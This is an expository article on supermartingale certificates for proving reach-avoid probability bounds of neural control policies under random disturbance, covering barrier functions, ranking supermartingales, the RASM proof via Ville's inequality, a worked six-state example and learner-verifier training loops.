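# Supermartingale certificates for reach-avoid probabilities of neural policies

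## Neural policies under random disturbance and the probability of reaching a goal safely

A supermartingale certificate is a function that proves a lower bound on the probability that a system subject to chance behaves as intended. Researchers in control theory and formal verification use these certificates for controllers that must bring a system to a goal and keep it out of danger on the way. Increasingly, the controller is a neural network that takes the current state of the system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and outputs an action, such as a torque. A rule that maps each state to an action is called a policy.

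Engineers usually train neural policies by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network until its actions earn a high reward on average. A policy with a high average reward can still fail badly in some states. Some training methods come with theory about the optimal policy, but Abate, Contro and colleagues note in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) that this theory gives no guarantee for the policy that training produced, except possibly when there are finitely many states and actions.

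### The system and the guarantee

Time advances in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the state x(t) is a list of real numbers. At each step the policy π gives an action, chance supplies a disturbance ω(t), and a function f, the dynamics, determines the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), ω(t))

The disturbance is drawn independently from the same distribution at each time step. The dynamics, policy and disturbance together form the closed-loop system. This system is a Markov process, so the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state.

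*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) uses three such systems. The simplest has a two-dimensional state x(t) and the dynamics x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·g(u(t)) + ω(t), where A and B are fixed matrices, u(t) is the action, g limits the action to between −1 and 1, and the noise ω(t) has a triangular distribution. The others are a pendulum that the policy must hold upright while noise perturbs its state, and an agent that must get past two obstacles.

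The task itself consists of sets of states. The system starts somewhere in an initial set X₀. It should reach a target set T, and it should not enter an unsafe set U, which has no state in common with T. The reach-avoid probability from a starting state x₀ is

P(x₀) = Pr[ x(t) ∈ T for some t, and x(s) ∉ U for every s ≤ t ]

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) defines the verification problem as checking, for a given system, policy and threshold p, that P(x₀) ≥ p for every x₀ in X₀.

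The worst initial state therefore determines whether the guarantee holds, however well the policy does from the others. The system has no deadline for reaching the goal, although Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, also treat the version in which it must arrive within a fixed number of steps. The guarantee covers the system only until it arrives, which is a weakness if the system has to keep working afterwards but keeps the problem meaningful under heavy noise. Additive Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it eventually pushes a system out of any bounded safe region. The probability of staying safe forever is then 0, as Laurenti and Lahijanian observe in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023), but the probability of staying safe until arrival can still be close to 1.

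### What the methods assume

Checking the policy requires knowing f and the distribution of the disturbance. The guarantee is a theorem about that model, so it applies to a real machine only as far as the model is accurate. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the certificate may no longer satisfy its conditions if the deployed system departs from the model.

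Both f and the policy must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that changing the input by d changes the output by at most L·d. For example, if a road never rises or falls by more than 10 centimetres per metre, its height 50 metres from a surveyed point is within 5 metres of the surveyed height. Verification uses the constant in the same way to extend a result from one state to all the states around it. Ordinary continuity would not be enough, even on a bounded region. The square root is continuous between 0 and 1, but its graph becomes arbitrarily steep near 0, so no single L works. Neural networks with the usual activation functions do have Lipschitz constants, though they are often large.

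The state space must be compact (closed and bounded) so that finitely many small cells can cover it. Badings and colleagues also assume that the set of disturbances is compact. Žikelić and colleagues also allow unbounded noise, provided that its components are independent of one another. They need independence because their method numerically bounds an expected value over the noise. All the sets must be Borel measurable, which makes the probabilities well defined and holds for any set an engineer would write down. If there is an unsafe set, p must be below 1, because the conditions on the certificate contain the fraction 1/(1 − p).

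### What simulation can and cannot give

With f, π and the noise distribution in hand, the obvious thing to do is to run the system many times on a computer and count the successes. The name for this, when it comes with a statement of statistical accuracy, is statistical model checking. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give the standard calculation. To estimate a probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to make

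k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For an accuracy of one percentage point at 95% confidence this comes to 18,445 runs, which is cheap. The number of states does not appear in the formula, and simulation needs no insight into the dynamics. For many purposes it is the right tool.

Its result is nevertheless an estimate. At 95% confidence, up to one such interval in twenty misses the true value, and the output doesn't show which ones. Budde and colleagues found that many tools use textbook approximations whose intervals miss more often than the stated confidence level allows. With 50 runs and a nominal confidence of 90%, the most common of these, the Wald interval, contains the true probability less than 90% of the time for many values of that probability.

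High thresholds also require many runs. Concluding with 95% confidence that a policy fails at most once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure, and those runs support the conclusion for only one starting state. A test can draw the starting states at random as well. *SMC-ES* (2026), on the synthesis of control policies, uses a test of this general kind. If the test ends without a counterexample, the probability of failure is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. But that probability is an average over everything random in the test, including the starting state. It can stay within ε even if the policy always fails from a small set of initial states, whereas the reach-avoid requirement covers every initial state.

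The lack of a deadline is a further difficulty, because a run that has reached neither T nor U after ten thousand steps is not yet a success or a failure. In a finite system, one can check whether the run has entered a group of states that it can never leave and that contains no target, though Budde and colleagues point out that this may require storing a very large set of visited states. With continuous noise, a run almost never returns to exactly the same state, so this check is of little use. One can also stop runs at a time limit and count the unfinished ones as failures, which errs on the safe side but makes the policy look worse than it is.

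### Why nobody can check the states one by one

The alternative to sampling is to calculate. Let V(k, x) be the probability of reaching the target safely from state x within k steps. It is 1 if x is in T and 0 if x is in U. For all other states V(0, x) = 0, and for k ≥ 1

V(k, x) = E[ V(k−1, f(x, π(x), ω)) ]

where E is the expected value over the disturbance. In words, the chance of success from here is the average chance of success from wherever the next step leads. As k grows, V(k, x) climbs towards the reach-avoid probability P(x).

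If there are a thousand states, this is a table with a thousand entries, which a computer updates repeatedly until the values converge. If the state is a list of real numbers, the table has uncountably many entries, each an integral over a function known only through the previous table. Laurenti and Lahijanian write that the exact probability of staying safe is generally intractable even for simple linear systems, and it is no easier to compute when f contains a neural policy.

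Testing only a fine grid of states is not enough either. For a pendulum, a thousand values each for angle and speed give a million grid points, but good behaviour at all of them proves nothing about the states in between. A sound method, meaning one whose positive answers are always true, has to verify whole regions of states at once.

### A certificate or a finite model

Mazouz and colleagues sort existing work on reach-avoid problems into two established approaches. The first builds a finite abstraction, a model with finitely many states that each stand for a region of the real state space, and calculates the probability on that model. The second keeps the original state space and looks for a certificate, a function of the state whose local conditions imply the guarantee. Roughly, the function has to be low on the initial states, high on the unsafe ones, and decreasing on average at every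 step before the target is reached.

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes the drawbacks of abstractions and certificates. Abstractions tend to need a lot of time or memory, because the number of regions grows very quickly with the size of the system. Certificates avoid the finite model, but the difficulty then lies in finding the function. Failure to find one does not show that the policy is bad, because the search may have been poor.

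### Finite models: Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A finite Markov chain is a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the others. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of actions in some states, and each action has its own probabilities.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Markov chains and Markov decision processes (MDPs) with a children's board game, First Orchard. The players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. Four faces of the die each show a kind of fruit, and the player picks one piece of that kind. Another face moves the raven a step closer, and the last shows a basket, which lets the player pick any fruit. That choice makes the game an MDP. A fixed rule, such as always picking from the fullest tree, removes the choice and makes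 the game a Markov chain. The game is also a reach-avoid problem, with the empty trees as the target and the raven's arrival as the unsafe event.

The full game has around 22,500 states, which is small for a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the probability of such events in a finite model. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than ten billion states. The obstacle for neural policies is therefore the continuous state space, rather than size alone. An abstraction has to replace this space with finitely many regions, and states in the same region generally have different transition probabilities. Interval MDPs are used for this reason, since they only require each probability to be known to lie in some interval.

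### Certificates: supermartingales and the tools for checking them

A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. At each step on even ground, it moves 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 and slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4. The distance changes by −0.005 per step on average, so the sequence of distances is a supermartingale until the robot arrives. On a slope steep enough to make slips more likely than forward steps, the expected change is positive and the sequence is no longer a supermartingale.

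Nobody can verify such a property by hand for a neural network on a continuous state space. Much of the verification relies on two computational tools, in addition to Lipschitz constants.

Interval bound propagation passes a box of inputs through a network, layer by layer, to compute guaranteed bounds on the output. Consider a network with one input x, hidden units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 2x − 1), and output a − b. If x lies between 0 and 1, so do a and b, and the method bounds the output between −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but loose, since the true range is 0 to 0.5, because the method ignores that a and b depend on the same x. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds. For x between 0 and 0.5 the method gives 0 to 0.5, which is exact, and for x between 0.5 and 1 it gives −0.5 to 1. Badings and colleagues use this method to bound the values of a certificate on each cell of the state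 space, and report that the bounds are generally tighter than those from Lipschitz constants.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution. In verification, the formula describes a violation. For the network above, one could enter "x is between 0 and 1, and a − b is greater than 0.6". The solver finds no solution, which proves that the output never exceeds 0.6 on the interval. With 0.4 instead of 0.6, it returns a solution such as x = 0.45, which is a counterexample to the claimed bound. Abate describes this check as the step that extends a certificate from the sampled states used in training to all states. Mazouz and colleagues note that such methods scale poorly. In addition, no algorithm can decide all formulas that freely combine arithmetic with functions such as the sine.

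### A system with six states

A reader can follow the arguments by hand on a much smaller system. Its states are the whole numbers from 0 to 5. The target is 0, the unsafe state is 5, and every run starts at 1. Under a fixed policy, the state moves down by one with probability 2/3 and up by one with probability 1/3, independently of earlier moves. In the notation above, f(x, π(x), ω) = x + ω, where ω is the step of −1 or +1. A run ends when it reaches 0 or 5.

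This is a finite Markov chain. The run 1, 2, 1, 0 is a success and has probability 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27. The run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is a failure and has probability (1/3)⁴ = 1/81. Infinitely many other runs lead to each end, since the state can move among 1 to 4 for any number of steps. The reach-avoid probability is the total probability of the runs that end at 0.

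## The case for certificates and the theorem behind them

The reach-avoid probability of the six-state system is a sum over infinitely many runs, which can be arbitrarily long. With a certificate, we don't need to add up or simulate these runs. Neustroev (2026) describes a certificate in *The Treachery of Certificates* as "a single function on states whose values prove the guarantee", and compares it to the energy of a double pendulum with friction. The pendulum's motion is very hard to calculate, but friction keeps reducing its energy, so it must eventually come to rest. Energy is a function of the current state, and its continual decrease proves something about the entire motion.

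A supermartingale certificate works the same way, but it only has to decrease on average. Its conditions apply to single states and single steps, so they have no time limit, and the theorem behind them does not require a finite model. Žikelić and colleagues saw this as the main advantage over the finite models of the time. Those models introduce a small error at each step, so they have to be larger for longer tasks, and most covered only a fixed number of steps.

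From here on, V(x) denotes a certificate, not a probability. A certificate saves work because it has to satisfy only an inequality, whereas the exact probability has to satisfy an equation, the recursion for V(k, x) in the previous section, at every state. Many functions satisfy the inequality, and some of them are simple. Mazouz and colleagues derive their certificates from the recursion in this way and obtain lower bounds on the exact probability. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a reach-avoid certificate as any bounded function that gives such a lower bound. The bound may lie well below the exact probability.

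Finding the function is still the hard part, especially for neural policies, as *VeRecycle* (2025) confirms. Neustroev considers checking a candidate easy by comparison, but this depends on the state space. With six states, checking takes only arithmetic. On a continuous state space, Žikelić and colleagues check the conditions on a grid of points, so their method still uses a finite grid even though the theorem doesn't need one.

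### Stochastic barrier functions: safety without arrival

The reach-avoid certificate combines two older ones. Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas introduced the first, the stochastic barrier function, in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). They presented it together with a version for worst-case analysis in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007). Prajna's *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005) explains why it is often more useful to show that a system has a small probability of reaching the unsafe set than to analyze the worst case. Random noise usually has no hard limit, so some run can nearly always reach that set.

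*A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) defines a stochastic barrier function in discrete time as a function V that is nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 on the initial set X₀ and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set U. From any state where V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value after one step must be no higher than its current value. If such a V exists, the system avoids U forever with probability at least p. Prajna scales the function differently, requiring it to be at most γ on the initial states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones, and concludes that the probability of ever entering U is at most γ. Dividing Prajna's function by γ gives the 2023 form, with γ = 1 − p. In every system, the constant function 1 satisfies Prajna's conditions for γ = 1, but the resulting probability bound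 of 1 is useless.

A barrier function provides no evidence that the system ever reaches its target. Suppose a policy kept the six-state system in its starting state forever. Then V could be 1 on states 0 to 4 and 1,000,000 on state 5. The expected value of V would never rise, so the probability of reaching state 5 from state 1 would be at most one in a million, but the system would never reach the target, state 0, from there either.

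Prajna's method was also limited in practice to polynomial dynamics and polynomial barrier functions, because it computed the barrier functions by convex optimisation. Polynomials of higher degree can give better bounds but take more computation. *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, a thesis that develops several newer methods for finding barrier functions, still describes existing methods as often giving non-trivial results only for simple systems with few dimensions.

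### Ranking supermartingales: arrival without safety

The second line of earlier work concerns programs that draw random numbers. *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales* (Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan, 2013) introduced ranking supermartingales to prove that such a program stops with probability 1. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to control and trained a neural network as the supermartingale.

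A ranking supermartingale for a target set T is a continuous, nonnegative function V for which there is a number ε > 0 such that, at every state x outside T,

E[ V(f(x, π(x), ω)) ] ≤ V(x) − ε

If such a certificate V exists, the system reaches T with probability 1 from every state, and the expected number of steps from x₀ is at most V(x₀)/ε.

Control theorists already had stochastic Lyapunov functions for similar purposes. These must be exactly 0 on the target and positive elsewhere, but a trained network will hardly ever output exactly 0 on an entire region. A ranking supermartingale doesn't need any exact value. It must be nonnegative, but Lechner and colleagues point out that adding a constant is enough to ensure this, because a continuous function on a compact state space has a minimum. Adding the constant doesn't affect the function's decrease.

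On the six-state system, V(x) = x is a ranking supermartingale for the set {0, 5}, because the state falls by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 per step on average. A run from state 1 therefore ends with probability 1, after at most 1 ÷ 1/3 = 3 steps on average (the true average is about 2.5). Lechner and colleagues also show that the probability of needing at least t steps is at most V(x₀)/(εt), which is 1% for x₀ = 1, ε = 1/3 and t = 300. If the state can move only a limited distance per step, a second bound falls exponentially with t and gives about 0.01% for t = 300.

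This certificate does not account for unsafe states. If state 5 always sent the system back to state 4 instead of ending the run, V(x) = x would be a ranking supermartingale for the target 0 alone, since it would also fall by 1 from state 5. It would prove that every run reaches 0 with probability 1, even though about one run in 31 would pass through the unsafe state on the way. Ranking supermartingales also can't establish probabilities between 0 and 1. If a policy has a 10% chance of never reaching the target, no ranking supermartingale exists for it, so the method can't prove that it arrives with probability 90%.

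### The reach-avoid supermartingale

Žikelić and colleagues combined the two. For a threshold p below 1, a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) is a continuous function V on the state space with four properties:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state.
4. There is an ε > 0 such that E[ V(f(x, π(x), ω)) ] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside the target with V(x) < 1/(1 − p).

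The second and third conditions come from barrier functions, and the strict decrease condition comes from ranking supermartingales. For the system to enter U from an initial state, V has to increase by a factor of at least 1/(1 − p), which is ten for p = 0.9. But V decreases in expectation at every step before then.

Neustroev requires V to be at most α on the initial states and at least β on the unsafe ones, which gives the bound 1 − α/β. This bound depends only on the ratio of α to β, and Žikelić and colleagues fix the scale by setting α to 1.

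Their printed definition requires the decrease even where V is exactly 1/(1 − p), but their proof uses it only where V is lower. The difference matters for the six-state system because its run ends at state 5, where V can't decrease any further. Where V is above 1/(1 − p), the fourth condition requires nothing, even if the state is harmless, because a run that gets that high already counts as a failure in the proof.

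### The proof

The theorem is that if a RASM exists for T, U and p, then the reach-avoid probability is at least p from every initial state. The proof uses two facts about supermartingales. Let x₀ be an initial state and let λ = 1/(1 − p).

**The stopped process.** The sequence V(x(0)), V(x(1)), V(x(2)), ... need not be a supermartingale, because the conditions allow V to rise again after the system reaches the target T. The proof therefore uses a modified sequence M(t), which equals V(x(t)) until the first step at which the run enters T or V is at least λ. From that step on, M stays at λ if V was at least λ at that step, and at 0 if the run entered T with V below λ.

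M is a supermartingale. After the stop, it is constant. Before the stop, the modification never raises the next value, since it replaces a nonnegative number with 0 or a number of at least λ with λ. So the expected value of M(t+1) is at most that of V(x(t+1)), which by the fourth condition is at most V(x(t)) − ε = M(t) − ε.

Neustroev uses this step to distinguish a certificate, which is only a function of the state, from a supermartingale, which is a random process. Constructing a supermartingale from a certificate also requires the dynamics, a record of what is known at each time and a stopping rule. The same V can give several supermartingales. For instance, one could stop only when the run enters U, but then V would have to decrease at all the other states outside the target, including those where it exceeds λ.

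Joseph Doob proved that a nonnegative supermartingale M converges to a finite value with probability 1. M is like a share price that never falls below 0 and never rises on average. If the price kept swinging between two levels forever, a trader could make money on average by buying low and selling high, which is impossible with such a price.

The convergence of V does not guarantee that the run reaches the target. In the frozen system, V stays at 1 forever, so it converges, but the run never gets there.

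**Why ε forces an outcome.** Let τ be the step at which M stops. For every step that begins before the stop, the expected value of M falls by at least ε. After n steps this gives

E[M(n)] ≤ V(x₀) − ε · ( Pr[τ > 0] + Pr[τ > 1] + … + Pr[τ > n−1] )

The left side can't be negative, so the sum in brackets is at most V(x₀)/ε for every n. As n grows, this sum approaches the expected value of τ. The expected stopping time is therefore at most V(x₀)/ε, and the run stops with probability 1. One can think of V(x₀) as a budget from which each step takes at least ε on average. (This argument would work even without Doob's theorem.)

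The appendix of the paper by Žikelić and colleagues omits the division by ε from the bound on the expected time. The bound can't be right in general without it, since V(x) = x would then imply that the six-state system takes at most one step on average. The omission does not affect their theorem, which only needs the expected time to be finite.

The decrease in V needs a common positive minimum across states, because otherwise V can fall at every step without the system ever reaching the target. For example, a system without noise on the interval [0, 1], with target [0, 1/2], might move halfway towards 1/2 at each step. Starting from 1, it goes to 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, and never reaches the target, even though V(x) = x falls at every state outside it.

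**Ville's inequality.** It remains to bound the probability that M stops at λ. For a nonnegative supermartingale and any λ > 0,

Pr[ M(t) ≥ λ for some t ] ≤ E[M(0)] / λ

This is Ville's inequality. Suppose that a gambler has 1 euro, cannot go into debt and plays only games that are fair or unfavourable. The chance of ever holding 20 euros is then at most 1/20. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 euros. The average holding can't rise above 1 euro, but it is at least 20 euros times the chance of getting there, so this chance is at most 1/20. The proof in the appendix of Žikelić and colleagues uses the same reasoning, first for a limited number of rounds and then for an unlimited number.

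M(0) is at most 1 by the second condition, so M reaches λ = 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. Since the run stops with probability 1, M ends at 0 with probability at least p. In that case the run has entered the target, and V has stayed below λ until then. V is at least λ on every unsafe state by the third condition, so the run has not visited any of them.

Chatterjee and colleagues note that the bound on the probability of entering the unsafe set does not use ε. With ε = 0, Ville's inequality still bounds this probability by 1 − p, which is the theorem about stochastic barrier functions. The strict decrease is needed only to show that the run reaches the target set.

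The argument also shows that the reach-avoid probability from any starting state x is at least 1 − (1 − p)·V(x), which is a better guarantee than p when V(x) is below 1. This is a lower bound in the sense of *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. It is uninformative where V is above λ.

### Why p must stay below 1

For p = 1 the third condition would require V to be at least 1/0 on the unsafe states. No V can satisfy this even if 1/0 is read as infinity, because a continuous real-valued function on a compact state space has a finite maximum. Ville's inequality can't establish p = 1 either unless V(x₀) is 0, because its bound on the probability of failure, V(x₀)/λ, is otherwise positive for every finite λ.

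If there is no unsafe set, the third condition disappears and p = 1 becomes possible. The decrease must then hold at every state outside the target, and the RASM becomes a ranking supermartingale. If there is an unsafe set but the system can't enter it, a worst-case barrier certificate of the kind Prajna also studied can prove this by separating the unsafe set from every possible run. Together with a ranking supermartingale for the target, it would prove a reach-avoid probability of 1. This usually requires bounded disturbances.

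Thresholds close to 1 are possible but awkward. To certify a failure probability of at most one in a million, V must rise from 1 on the initial states to 1,000,000 on the unsafe ones. Such a steep function has a very large Lipschitz constant, so some later methods use its logarithm, the logRASM.

### Three certificates for the six-state system

The six-state system shows how much the proven probability and the bound on the number of steps depend on the choice of V. The table gives the values of three valid certificates. The proven probability is 1 − 1/V(5), the largest p that the third condition allows, and the bound on the number of steps is V(1)/ε.

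| | V(x) = x | V(x) = 1.9^(x−1) | V(x) = (2^x − 1 + 0.1x)/1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 (target) | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| State 1 (initial) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State 2 | 2 | 1.90 | 2.91 |
| State 3 | 3 | 3.61 | 6.64 |
| State 4 | 4 | 6.86 | 14.00 |
| State 5 (unsafe) | 5 | 13.03 | 28.64 |
| Largest valid ε | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| Proven reach-avoid probability | 0.800 | 0.923 | 0.965 |
| Bound on the mean number of steps | 3 | 63 | 33 |

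All three functions are nonnegative and equal 1 at the initial state, so the first two conditions hold. The third holds by the choice of p. We still need to check the expected decrease at states 1 to 4, where V is below V(5).

Each step goes down with probability 2/3 and up with probability 1/3, so for V(x) = x the expected next value is 2/3·(x − 1) + 1/3·(x + 1) = x − 1/3. V therefore decreases by 1/3 in expectation at each of the four states. Since V(5) = 5, V proves that the reach-avoid probability is at least 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

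For V(x) = 1.9^(x−1), a step down divides the value by 1.9 and a step up multiplies it by 1.9. The expected next value is V(x) × (2/3 ÷ 1.9 + 1/3 × 1.9), or about 0.984 V(x), so V falls by about 1.6% per step in expectation. The expected decrease is smallest at state 1, where V is 1, so ε is about 0.016. Since V(5) = 1.9⁴ ≈ 13.03, the bound is 1 − 1/13.03, or about 0.923.

The third function is easiest to check in two parts. The expected next value of 2^x − 1 is 2/3·2^(x−1) + 1/3·2^(x+1) − 1 = 2^x − 1, so this part does not change on average. The other part, 0.1x, falls by 0.1/3 per step on average. After division by 1.1, the total expected decrease is 1/33 at each state, or about 0.03. V(5) is 31.5/1.1 ≈ 28.64, and the bound is about 0.965.

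The true reach-avoid probability is 30/31, or about 0.968, which can be calculated exactly because the system is finite. All three bounds are correct, but they imply quite different things about the policy. Someone with only the first certificate could not rule out a failure rate of one in five, although the true rate is one in 31.

The bounds are not valid without the fourth condition. For example, the function V(x) = 2.5^(x−1) is nonnegative, equals 1 at state 1 and is about 39.06 at state 5. If the first three conditions were enough, they would give a lower bound of about 0.974, which is higher than the true probability. But from state 1 the expected next value of V is 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 2.5 = 1.1, so V rises on average, which violates the fourth condition, and it is not a RASM.

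The bound from a valid certificate has slack because Ville's inequality allows for the whole starting value of 1 ending up at the unsafe level. In a real run, part of that value is lost through the expected decrease, and part may remain as the value of V at the target. For V(x) = x, state 5 contributes 5 × 1/31, or about 0.16. The other 0.84 is lost in steps that each reduce V by 1/3 on average, so the bound on failure is about six times too high. For V(x) = 1.9^(x−1), about 0.42 goes to state 5 and 0.51 remains at the target, where V is 0.53 although the proof only needs it to be nonnegative. Changing the base does not remove the slack, because a base of 2 or more violates the fourth condition, and with bases just below 2 the reach-avoid bound stays under 1 − 1/2⁴, or 0.9375.

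The third function avoids both losses almost completely because it is 0 at the target and its decrease is small, so 0.92 of the starting value goes to state 5. Making the factor 0.1 smaller, and adjusting 1.1 to match, brings the bound as close to 30/31 as one likes but also shrinks ε. A small ε is a practical problem for neural certificates, because any error in calculating the expected value has to be smaller than the decrease. It also weakens the guarantee about time. The first certificate has the worst probability bound but limits the average length of a run to 3 steps, compared with 33 for the third and 63 for the second.

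Using the two parts of the third function separately gives the exact answer. The function 2^x − 1 is a stochastic barrier function and shows that the probability of reaching state 5 is at most 1/31. The function x is a ranking supermartingale for the set {0, 5} and shows that a run reaches this set with probability 1. Together they prove a reach-avoid probability of at least 30/31. A RASM must prove both facts with one function, and in this example the strict decrease it requires makes the bound slightly weaker.

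The slack can be much larger for neural certificates. Žikelić and colleagues trained a ranking supermartingale without regard to the unsafe set, rescaled it to be at most 1 on the initial states, and read off the bound from its lowest value on the unsafe states. On the pendulum, this proved a reach-avoid probability of 47.9%, compared with 92.1% for a RASM. On the two-dimensional system, the figures were 83.4% and 93.3%. On the task with two obstacles, the rescaled function failed to give a bound, while the RASM proved 90.4%. Training a RASM also adjusted the policy in these experiments, so part of the gap may come from better policies.

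## Training the certificate network, with or without changing the policy

Simple algebra was enough to find certificates for the six-state system, but it rarely works for a neural policy on a continuous state space. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as the certificate V. The usual procedure, which *VeRecycle* describes as the state of the art, alternates between a learner, which trains a candidate for V, and a verifier, which checks it. If the candidate fails, the verifier returns states where the check failed, and the learner uses these counterexamples in the next round of training.

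Žikelić and colleagues built this loop for reach-avoid supermartingales. It can train only V, with the policy frozen, or train both networks. Freezing the policy tests whether that policy can be certified, while training both networks searches for one that can be.

### Starting the loop

Training two networks at once with several objectives is unstable, so the loop starts from a policy that already works to some extent. Žikelić and colleagues train this initial policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a reward of +1 for each step in the target set, −1 for each step in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere.

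The certificate network V takes a state and outputs one number. Its last operation is the softplus function, ln(1 + e^z), which turns any number z into a positive one. For example, −3 becomes about 0.05, while 10 stays almost exactly 10. V is nonnegative at every state whatever the weights are, so the first of the four conditions needs no training or checking. A logRASM doesn't need softplus, because its exponential is always positive.

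The first training points come from a grid over the state space. The learner keeps three lists of grid points: those in the initial set, those in the unsafe set, and those outside the target.

### One loss term for each condition

The learner adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the candidate violates the conditions at the training points. Three terms of the loss correspond to the three remaining conditions:

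- **Initial:** the largest value of max(V(x) − 1, 0) over the initial points.
- **Unsafe:** the largest value of max(1/(1 − p) − V(x), 0) over the unsafe points.
- **Decrease:** the average of max(m(x) − V(x) + c, 0) over the points outside the target, where m(x) is an estimate of the expected value of V after one step and c is a safety margin for the states between grid points.

Suppose p = 0.9 in the six-state system, so V must be at least 10 at state 5. The margin c can be 0 here because the lists contain every state. For V(x) = x, the initial and decrease terms are 0 and the unsafe term is 10 − 5 = 5, so gradient descent would raise V(5). But if V(5) rises to 10 and nothing else changes, the expected next value from state 4 becomes 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10, or about 5.33. This is more than V(4) = 4, so the decrease term becomes positive. Training also has to raise the values at the states in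 between, until V is something like 1.9^(x−1), for which all three terms are 0.

No general formula is known for the expected value of a neural network over random noise, so the learner computes the estimate m(x) by sampling. It draws N disturbances, computes the next state for each, and averages V over those states.

The decrease term depends on the policy through those next states. If the policy is trainable, gradient descent also changes its weights so that its actions lead to states with lower V. This is how the loop repairs a policy, but it only helps if V is low in the target set. Žikelić and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes the lowest value of V into that set. They found that this sometimes kept the policy from drifting away from its goal.

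The loss also penalizes the Lipschitz constants of both networks. The margin c grows with these constants, so the verifier needs a very fine grid if the networks are steep. The learner calculates an upper bound on each constant by taking the largest column sum of absolute weights in each layer and multiplying the results. The penalty applies only when this bound exceeds a chosen limit. The bound can be loose. For the small network a − b from the first section, it is 3 × 1 = 3, although the output never changes by more than 1 per unit of x.

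The penalty also conflicts with the unsafe term. In the pendulum task of Žikelić and colleagues, some initial states are only 0.3 away from unsafe ones. A certificate for p = 0.9 must rise from 1 to 10 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 9/0.3 = 30.

### Why a loss of zero is not a proof

V can have zero loss and still violate a condition, because the loss is computed at only finitely many points and the violation could be anywhere between them. The loss can also be zero despite a violation at a training point, because the decrease term depends on sampled noise. For example, V(x) = 2.5^(x−1) from the previous section equals 1 at state 1, and its expected value after one step is 1.1. If the learner estimates this expected value from 16 random steps, the estimate is below 1 about 34% of the time, and the decrease term at state 1 is then 0 even though V violates the condition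 there.

The loss can also be positive for a valid certificate. Sampling error can make a condition appear violated when it holds, and the decrease term as printed includes grid points in the unsafe set, where the fourth condition does not apply.

Badings and colleagues train a logRASM in a similar loop. They add small constants to the loss terms so that the conditions hold strictly at the training points when the loss is zero, and they draw new random points in every pass of training. Both measures make the check more likely to succeed, but the check is still needed. For continuous time, *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds the loss from guaranteed bounds over whole cells of the state space, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold.

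In the loop for RASMs, the verifier provides the proof. It replaces the sample average with a guaranteed upper bound on the expected value and extends the result from the grid points to all states, as the next section explains.

### Counterexamples and the answer "unknown"

If the check succeeds, the loop ends and the policy has its guarantee. If the decrease check fails at a grid point, that point joins the list for the decrease term. If a grid cell fails the initial or unsafe check, any of its corners that lie in the initial or unsafe set join the corresponding list. Training then continues with the longer lists, and the next check uses a finer grid. A new round does not always help, because removing one violation can create another elsewhere.

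Some candidates fail verification only because the grid is too coarse. Suppose that V is at most 1 at an initial state, but the verifier's upper bound for the surrounding cell is 1.1. Splitting the cell may tighten the bound enough to pass. If V itself is 1.1 at that state, which Badings and colleagues call a hard violation, no finer grid can help. Their verifier keeps refining the grid as long as it finds no hard violations, and otherwise sends all the failing points back to the learner. Because there can be very many failing points, the learner stores them in lists of fixed size and replaces a random part of each list in every round.

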